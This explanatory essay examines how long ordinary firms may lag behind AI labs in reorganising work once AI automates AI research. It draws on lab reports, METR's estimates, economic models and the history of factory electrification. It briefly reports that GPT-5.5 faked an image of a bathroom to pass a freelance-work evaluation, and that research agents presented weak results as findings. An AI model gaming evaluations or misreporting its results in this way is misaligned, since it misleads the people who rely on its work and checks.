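# The lag between automated AI research and changed business practice

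## The two kinds of automation and the time between them

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems with less and less human help. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, both report that their models do a growing share of this work. Most other companies have given their staff AI tools but have not changed their organisational practice, meaning how a company divides work, makes decisions, checks results and assigns responsibility. The lag between automated AI research and changed business practice is the time from when AI does most AI research to when ordinary companies have changed to a comparable degree. Forecasts of the lag range from a year or two to several decades. Forecasters who agree on everything else can still differ by years if they choose different start or end dates.

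AI agents do much of this work. These are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. An agent might find a bug in a program, write a fix, run the tests and try again if they fail.

### Automatable work and automated work

Work can be automatable long before anyone automates it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call AI research automatable when AI can, on its own, improve technology at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. They add that companies might keep employing human researchers after that point, because the technology spreads slowly or because of regulation. The same distinction applies to claims handling at an insurer, which becomes automatable once AI can settle claims as well as the staff do for the same money, but is automated only when the insurer lets AI settle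 them.

The condition of equal cost is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of AI computing a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. An insurer comparing such a bill with a claims clerk's wages may find it too expensive, even if a laboratory may think the results worth paying for.

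In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use four terms to describe how advances in AI come to change businesses. "Invention" is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" is the development of products that people and businesses can use. "Adoption" is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and "diffusion" is the wider social process through which adoption increases. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law: building the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt it widely is diffusion.

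Automating AI research speeds up invention directly. It may also speed up innovation, since much of product development is writing software. Adoption still requires someone in the firm to decide to use the technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the diffusion of a sufficiently disruptive technology may require new company structures, social norms and laws. For this reason, they forecast that the economic effects of AI will take decades, even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit.

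### Where the lag starts and ends

Consider an insurer that settles claims for water damage in homes. A clerk registers each claim and checks it against the policy. An adjuster estimates the repair cost and looks for signs of fraud, and a manager approves any payment above a set limit. Suppose, for illustration only, that AI does most AI research from March 2028, and that the insurer's history runs as follows.

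| What counts as the end of the lag | Date at this insurer | Length of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| First use: adjusters get a tool that summarises claim files | June 2026 | minus 21 months |
| Redesign: agents settle small claims, and adjusters handle disputes and audit a sample | September 2030 | 30 months |
| Measured result: the cost of handling a claim falls clearly below its old level | March 2033 | 60 months |

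Every row describes the same company and the same technology. If the lag ends at first use, it is negative, because the insurer bought its tool before AI research was mostly automated. First use is also a poor marker of change. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

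Redesign is the end point that best fits the definition of the lag. In an AI laboratory, automation changes who does the work and who checks it, and a comparable change at the insurer would have to do the same. The measured result comes later still, because the insurer first has to pay for new procedures, training, data and management, which economists call complementary investment. Productivity may stall or fall in the meantime and rise afterwards, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. A measured result is also hard to attribute to the technology, since a winter with few frozen pipes would change the insurer's figures too.

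The start date matters just as much. Starting the count in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a much less capable research system, would lengthen the lag to redesign in the same example from 30 months to 48. Anyone estimating the lag also has to say which firms the estimate covers. One insurer's redesign is a case of adoption, but a claim about insurers in general concerns diffusion and needs a threshold, such as half the firms in the market.

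The lag has two parts. The capability gap is the part that exists because AI that is good at AI research cannot yet do other business work reliably. The adoption lag is the part that remains once AI can do the work, and it comes from purchasing, reorganisation, law and trust. Write *s* for the date on which AI research is mostly automated, *c* for the date on which AI can handle claims reliably at equal cost, and *e* for the date of the redesign. If *c* falls after *s*, then

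*e* − *s* = (*c* − *s*) + (*e* − *c*)

where the first bracket is the capability gap and the second is the adoption lag. If AI could handle the insurer's claims from March 2029, the 30 months in the example would divide into a capability gap of 12 months and an adoption lag of 18. If *c* falls before *s*, there is no capability gap, and the whole of the lag is adoption lag. The division tells an insurer, or a government, what would shorten the wait: better models do nothing for a delay that comes from a legal requirement that a person review each refusal.

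In practice the two parts overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what a company knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn by trial and error in each sector, and for complex tasks in each organisation. An agent may therefore become reliable at water-damage claims only after an insurer has let it handle some, in which case part of the capability gap closes only through adoption. A company can also clean up its data and rewrite its procedures before the models are ready, which shortens the later adoption lag.

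### How far AI research automation had gone by late 2026

The most quoted figure concerns code. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company put the share of its merged code written by Claude, its family of models, at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that has passed into the company's working software. The share is Anthropic's own count, and it measures one activity among many. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of the code had since become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company itself described as a case of Amdahl's law. According to that law, if a fraction *p* of a process becomes *k* times faster, the process as a whole becomes

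1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. If writing code took half of all research time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go twice as fast and no faster.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September. Campbell (2026) reported the headline figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One instance of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate instance then rated the result on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). At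 AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "collaboration" or above, and none had reached AL5. The rise is steep, but Anthropic's own model supplied the ratings. The percentages also count tasks regardless of their importance, so debugging a training run and deciding which model to train next could each count as one task.

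OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent work, even if the agent spends them on a dead end. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

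OpenAI's own data show that the agents still needed people. In the roughly six months to July, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. These figures are also self-reported, and an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. They deserve somewhat more weight than the announcement of the intern, since OpenAI had little to gain from publishing them.

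Independent evidence on whole research projects is scarce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, obtained two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

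The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, which the team counted as unambiguous rejections. The agents had proposed hypotheses close to those of the human authors, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats and didn't change their approach.

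Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Nearly all the same failures occurred when one project was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in software that OpenAI built for it, so the original software probably did not cause them. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models, and better models could overturn the result. As of mid-2026, the result suggests that agents had taken over the engineering in AI research well before they could judge which findings were worth having.

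During the autumn, people disagreed about how all this had affected the pace of progress. The commentator Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

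METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about that number.

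Anthropic's statement in August that it had not doubled its pace is therefore no longer the best estimate, though it could still have been right given METR's range. METR's estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

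Staff surveys produce far larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and one person's gain does not become the company's gain if the work then waits for review or computing time. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

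That last point affects when the lag starts. A laboratory can double its pace while people still lead most of the work, as seems to have happened at Anthropic. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in that direction.

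Pace still matters for how soon the start arrives, because a gain in research speed can feed on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as a ratio:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is the potential boost that better AI gives to later research, *χ* is the fraction of that boost that survives review, testing and integration into the next model, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains compound when *R* exceeds one. *χ* can be high with people still in the process if they check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently. A backlog of unreviewed code lowers *χ*.

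Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition, with rough numbers. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think this effect has been rising. The 9% estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it shares the weakness of such reports, and it was calculated before METR's November findings.

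By mid-November 2026, nobody had shown that AI did most of the research at either company, so the lag had not begun. Dates for its start, including OpenAI's target of March 2028, are forecasts. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic within the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind on this several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's results would put full self-improvement less than a year away. If that were right, the lag would start in 2027, and an insurer that redesigned its claims work in September 2030 would be about three years behind.

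## Whether AI that can do research can also do ordinary business work

In the insurer example, the capability gap lasted twelve months. Nobody knows how long the real gap will be, or whether there will be one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. On their view, ordinary companies would automate much of their work before anyone fully automated research, and the lag could be negative. Other economists think AI could become excellent at AI research while remaining unreliable at much of what companies do, and then the gap could last for years.

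### The argument that broad automation comes first

Erdil and Barnett made their case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were answering the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all named faster research as a main benefit of AI. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Research and development accounts for a small part of economic growth.
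2. Much of the value of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so companies have more to gain from automating other work.
3. A researcher's whole job takes a wide range of abilities, and abstract reasoning is only one of them.
4. AI with all of those abilities could do most other jobs too, and many routine jobs need fewer of them.

They concluded that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research, and that science would speed up dramatically only afterwards.

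The growth figures come mostly from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimates that privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett added a similar amount for public research, bringing the total to roughly 0.4 points. Output per hour of labour grew by about 1.9% a year, so research explains roughly 20% of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Better management, practice and the spread of known techniques account for much of the rest. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI system that could do either kind of work would have a far larger market outside research.

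These figures show which work is worth the most money, but not which work AI will be able to do first. They also cover research of every kind, and AI research is unusual because the AI it produces can do more of it. Erdil and Barnett addressed that possibility separately, arguing that AI researchers would need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and that a shortage of one could hold back the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and one estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If ideas and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are, software improvements alone would raise efficiency less than tenfold before computing power ran short. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, so this part of their case relies on an analogy with manufacturing.

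Erdil and Barnett used medical scientists as their example of the abilities that research demands. A US government survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for that job, and they guessed that six need only abstract reasoning, by which they meant language, logic and mathematics. Those six include writing articles, applying for grants and advising physicians, but only one of the job's five most important tasks, standardising drug dosages and procedures. The other four involve such things as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and it also classed much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex use of a computer.

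### How AI research differs from laboratory medicine

A medical scientist's work is a poor guide to an AI researcher's, which involves no tissue samples and happens almost entirely on a computer. Many of the results are also easy to check. An agent can change a training program, measure whether the error fell, and try again hundreds of times. The same measurements can also serve as a training signal for the next model. The premise about the range of abilities therefore holds for much of science but is weaker for AI research, where the lag begins.

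Critics of the essay gave other reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the first capable systems are expensive to run. Research also rewards the best idea out of many, so a system that is often wrong but occasionally brilliant can still be useful. In insurance, by contrast, brilliant handling of nine fraudulent claims does not make up for paying the tenth. Few rules require that a person do AI research, and AI companies know the work firsthand and have detailed records of how their staff do it.

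Some parts of AI research are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks. Some are close to routine, such as watching a training run and catching faults. Others require what researchers call taste, such as deciding whether a training method that worked on a small model deserves a much larger run. Benchmarks also don't measure how hard it is to coordinate several projects at once without a clear criterion for success. When Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected agents' papers, the agents had done all the engineering but failed at this kind of judgement.

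Erdil and Barnett may still well be right about a narrower claim, that fully automating AI research could require planning, judgement and coordination that would also be useful in an insurer's head office. Doing most AI research may require much less, because people can keep the parts that AI does badly. The lag starts when AI does most of the research, so a capability gap can open even if AI that does all of it could also run a claims department.

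In later replies to critics, Barnett said he meant that automating research alone would raise output much less than automating labour broadly, and that he expected AI to match or surpass people at virtually all tasks in the long run. This version of his thesis is easier to defend, but it concerns the size of the gains, so AI research could be automated years before insurance and still contribute less to the economy.

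### Events to late 2026

The original essay predicted that waves of automation would displace workers on a large scale, and that most people would notice, before AI had transformative effects on science or growth. Job losses by late 2026 were smaller than that. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of the American workforce. Companies also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

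Meanwhile, Claude had come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. AI use had therefore advanced further in AI research than in ordinary business, the opposite of the predicted order. But the prediction was about full automation, and neither had been fully automated. Use is also a poor measure of ability here, because an AI laboratory gets the newest models first and employs the people who built them. Tests that give AI ordinary work are better evidence, because their results don't depend on whether companies have bought it.

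The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on real freelance work. It consists of 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

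When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3% on 10 November. The next best model scored 21.3%.

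This large rise counts against the idea that AI was improving only at research. Some of it reflects better use of the models, since by July the evaluators were giving each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. The projects are also unlike most jobs. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the median project paid $200, and that the index leaves out physical work, assignments that run for months and conversations with the client. An adjuster's day consists largely of such conversations.

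The time a person needs for a task turned out to be a poor guide to whether AI could do it. In the July results, agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. In software work, by contrast, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, so forecasters measure progress by the length of task a model can complete. The Center for AI Safety concluded that this method fails for remote work in general. A forecast of when AI will complete month-long programming projects is therefore little help in predicting when it could settle a disputed claim that takes an adjuster twenty minutes.

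The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models correctly, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the three-dimensional model could tell. A company using AI to check AI's work would have had the same problem, whereas a researcher can check whether a program runs faster by timing it.

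Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October. They gave three reasons why benchmarks make AI look more capable than this: benchmarks compare new models with old ones and not with people, favour tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes become training targets. A later round covered six models, among them the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

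Epoch is one small research organisation, and its tasks are more like an AI laboratory's than an insurer's. If models couldn't yet replace its staff, they were probably further from replacing people whose work is less well documented.

### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues allow for a capability gap in their economic model of AI progress. They separate narrow abilities, which help improve AI's own algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but only the narrow abilities contribute to further research. AI could therefore get faster and faster at improving AI while its usefulness to a business such as an insurer grew at the same pace as before.

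The loop runs from more efficient algorithms to more capable AI, then to more research and back to the algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if one trip around it produces a gain larger than the one that started it. As a formula, the condition is

*g* × *u* × *m* > 1

Here *m* is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms get more efficient. A 1% efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so *m* is about 6.5. The term *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one additional point, and *g* is the return to that effort, which is about one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires *u* to exceed 1/6.5, which gives the 15% threshold.

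Suppose a discovery makes algorithms 10% more efficient, which adds 0.65 points of capability. If each point raised research effort by 15%, effort would rise by about 10%, which would eventually yield another 10% gain, and the process would sustain itself. At the estimated 9% per point, effort rises by only about 6%, the next gain is smaller, and the effect of the original discovery fades.

The 9% figure comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Passing the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

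Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result falls to about 4% per point. Engineers' labour is also only one input to research, so a gain in their productivity overstates the gain in research effort. On the other hand, the value of each point has probably been rising, which an average over 16 points doesn't show. The assumed return of one is also doubtful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may have been growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If efficiency did not grow faster too, the return is below one and the threshold is above 15%. The loop had probably not become self-sustaining by the time Cunningham and colleagues published in September, but it might with somewhat better models.

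Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, AI's broad abilities might not accelerate. They can accelerate only if each gain in algorithmic efficiency keeps improving AI at ordinary work about as much as before. That might stop if, for example, AI has run out of data on such work. The insurer's dates show how much depends on this. As before, the dates are invented, and the insurer redesigns its claims work 18 months after AI can handle claims.

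| Case | AI does most AI research | AI can handle claims | Capability gap | Lag to redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop stays too weak to sustain itself | March 2028 | March 2029 | 12 months | 30 months |
| Only narrow abilities accelerate | March 2027 | March 2029 | 24 months | 42 months |
| Narrow and broad abilities accelerate | March 2027 | June 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |

If only narrow abilities accelerate, the lag is a year longer than with a weak loop, even though the insurer changes on the same day. A longer lag therefore does not prove that companies have become slower. If both narrow and broad abilities accelerate, nearly all of the lag is adoption lag, and the company's speed matters most.

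Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the fastest progress in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, and slower progress in messier fields. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits this view, because the finding concerned well-specified tasks.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the gap might persist because AI gets good at what it can practise, and most work gives it nothing to practise on. Programmers have left behind millions of programs, which are the work itself, while other professions have mostly left descriptions of their work. An AI model's training data may include every manual on water damage but no record of a single insurance claim from the first telephone call to the final payment, and learning more efficiently from data would not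 help if such records don't exist.

Reed also doubts that AI companies could simulate what is missing. Automated researchers would have no way to tell whether a simulated customer behaves like a real one, so they would end up improving test scores rather than real performance. He notes that even on one well-known programming test, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He concludes that AI will acquire most business skills only by doing business. If so, faster AI research does little to close the capability gap, and companies that delay adoption also delay the improvements they are waiting for.

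The argument is probably too strong. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include logos, sound effects and reports, none of which a computer can easily grade, yet AI's success rate on the index rose sixteenfold in about a year. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* found no sign that language models were becoming far better than people in just one narrow domain, as AlphaGo did in Go, and described current AI as broad. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for spillovers. An automated researcher built only to raise benchmark scores might still discover a way for models to learn from a few examples on the job, which would help an insurer immediately. Reed's reasoning is more convincing for work that depends on a company's private records or on how particular people react.

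### Missing abilities or slow adoption

When companies haven't changed how they work, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel blames the AI rather than the companies. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption to avoid admitting what the models cannot do.

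Patel argues that AI must lack something employees have, because otherwise companies would already be buying it on a huge scale, and they are not. Companies hire constantly and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and they often choose badly. AI should be easier to take on, since it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, copies of it could share what they learn, and a company that liked one copy could order a thousand more.

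He had made the same case two months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he pointed out that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below the wages of knowledge workers. Revenue is an uncertain guide to what AI can do, though. If competition pushed the price of AI far below the wage of the person it replaced, AI companies might earn little even from work that AI had taken over completely.

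Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. His video editors are much better after six months than on their first day because they have learned what he and his audience like. He rates a language model's work at picking the best clips from a transcript seven out of ten, but he cannot help the model improve as he would an employee. In the essay, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so training a model for each would cost more than it saved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the inability to keep learning is a major obstacle, according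 to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic did not yet have AI equal to the best human experts in every field, but he insisted that slow diffusion is real. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A single developer can set it up and start using it at once, but at a large company, lawyers have to approve the purchase, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to set up access for everyone. Senior managers who don't work closely with AI have to understand why spending, say, $50 million on it makes sense, then explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to introduce the product to 3,000 developers.

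Amodei said that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and some were taking shortcuts in their purchasing procedures. Still, individual enthusiasts and start-ups begin using a product many months before a large food company does. He expected that even far more capable AI would take some years to spread.

The example is persuasive because both kinds of customer can buy the same product. If a start-up uses Claude Code productively in March and the food company begins in November, the model's limitations cannot explain the eight-month delay, unless the food company's software is much harder to work on. Amodei sells the product and gave no figures for individual companies, but his account of the steps is specific enough for a customer to check. Patel granted that such steps cause a slight slowdown.

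The hiring comparison also leaves out the arrangements that companies have spent decades developing for human employees. A company that hires a claims clerk already has an employment contract, a manager, a training course and an idea of who is responsible if the clerk makes a mistake. It has to work out equivalent arrangements for an AI agent first, even if the agent would do the job better.

Amodei said that AI may not need to learn as people do. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code at the start of each task. Models could already take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought this might be enough for most purposes, and that there was a good chance of AI that learns continually within a year or two. He also said that deployment was held back partly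 because models were not yet reliable enough at operating ordinary software through a screen.

Patel's strongest point in reply was that code is a special case, because programmers write down most of what a newcomer needs to know. An insurer's rules for unusual claims may exist only in the memory of three adjusters, where a model has no access to them. Patel also mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got less done.

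Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1 billion a year to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025. Amodei saw this as fast but limited diffusion, while Patel could say that revenue rose because the models improved. As long as new models keep arriving, sales growth fits both explanations.

Holding the model constant would separate Patel's explanation from Amodei's. Suppose that companies could buy only today's models for the next three years. If Patel is right, the use of AI would level off soon after companies had tried the models and found out what they couldn't do. If Amodei is right, use would keep rising for years as more companies finished their approvals and reorganised their work. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, but comparing companies that start using the same version of a model at different times would be a rough substitute. If the late starters get results as good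 as the early ones did, then the model's ability was not what held them back.

An insurer could also test Patel's claim about learning directly by giving an agent and a new clerk the same insurance claims, files and corrections from a supervisor for six months. If the clerk's error rate falls and the agent's stays where it was in the first week, the agent lacks the ability Patel describes. If the agent does as well as the clerk by the end and the insurer still takes another 18 months to use it, those months are adoption lag.

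Epoch AI's tests on its own work come closest to this so far. Its staff wanted to know whether AI could do their jobs, and they didn't need a head office's approval to try it, but the models still fell short. That result supports Patel's view where whole jobs are concerned. Amodei's example supports the view that large companies lose months to their own procedures, but it concerns programming, where the models were already worth buying.

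## Why companies take years to reorganise around a new technology

Large companies can take months to approve and buy a new product. They have usually taken years to reorganise their work around it, even when it worked well from the start. Economists attribute much of this delay to the complementary investment needed to benefit from a new technology. Their standard example is the electrification of American factories, which took about forty years.

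### How factories changed when they electrified

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly despite a wave of inventions in microelectronics and communications. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, looked for an explanation in the history of electric power. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

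A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor, while leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Fire could spread between floors through the holes cut for the belts. Operators also spent a good deal of time filling oilers and tightening belts.

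Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. For about a decade, most of those who tried it replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts, while the building, the rows of machines and the jobs stayed the same.

During the 1890s, some companies began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then put related machines in one department and switch that department off when it had no work. In 1897, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

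The largest change came when companies gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry material anywhere in the building, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that manufacturers could spread production along a single storey. Operators no longer looked after belts and could specialise more and use more of their own judgement. Employers placed more value on reliable, long-serving staff, because a mistake could disrupt the whole flow of work.

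In 1901, the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving had often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Manufacturers pleased with their motors were probably the most likely to report results, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Still, the reports help to explain why replacing only the engine achieved so little. The gains came from the new layout. Energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a large saving in coal barely reduced the total cost.

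Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. American manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing in that decade.

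Several delays contributed to the forty years. Electricity from power companies became cheap only between about 1914 and 1917. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Factory owners with working steam plants had little reason to scrap them, which David and Wright consider the main cause of slow adoption before the 1920s. One shoe factory in Maine still turned its shafts with an electric motor in 1962. Know-how was also scarce. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free, because motors alone did not make a factory more productive. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many purposes.

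The forty-year figure overstates how long owners took to reorganise once they could, because cheap power and suitable machines did not exist for much of that time. That part of the delay is closer to a capability gap than to an adoption lag. The dozen years from 1917 to 1929 are a better guide to the adoption lag, although owners in the 1920s benefited from what others had learned earlier.

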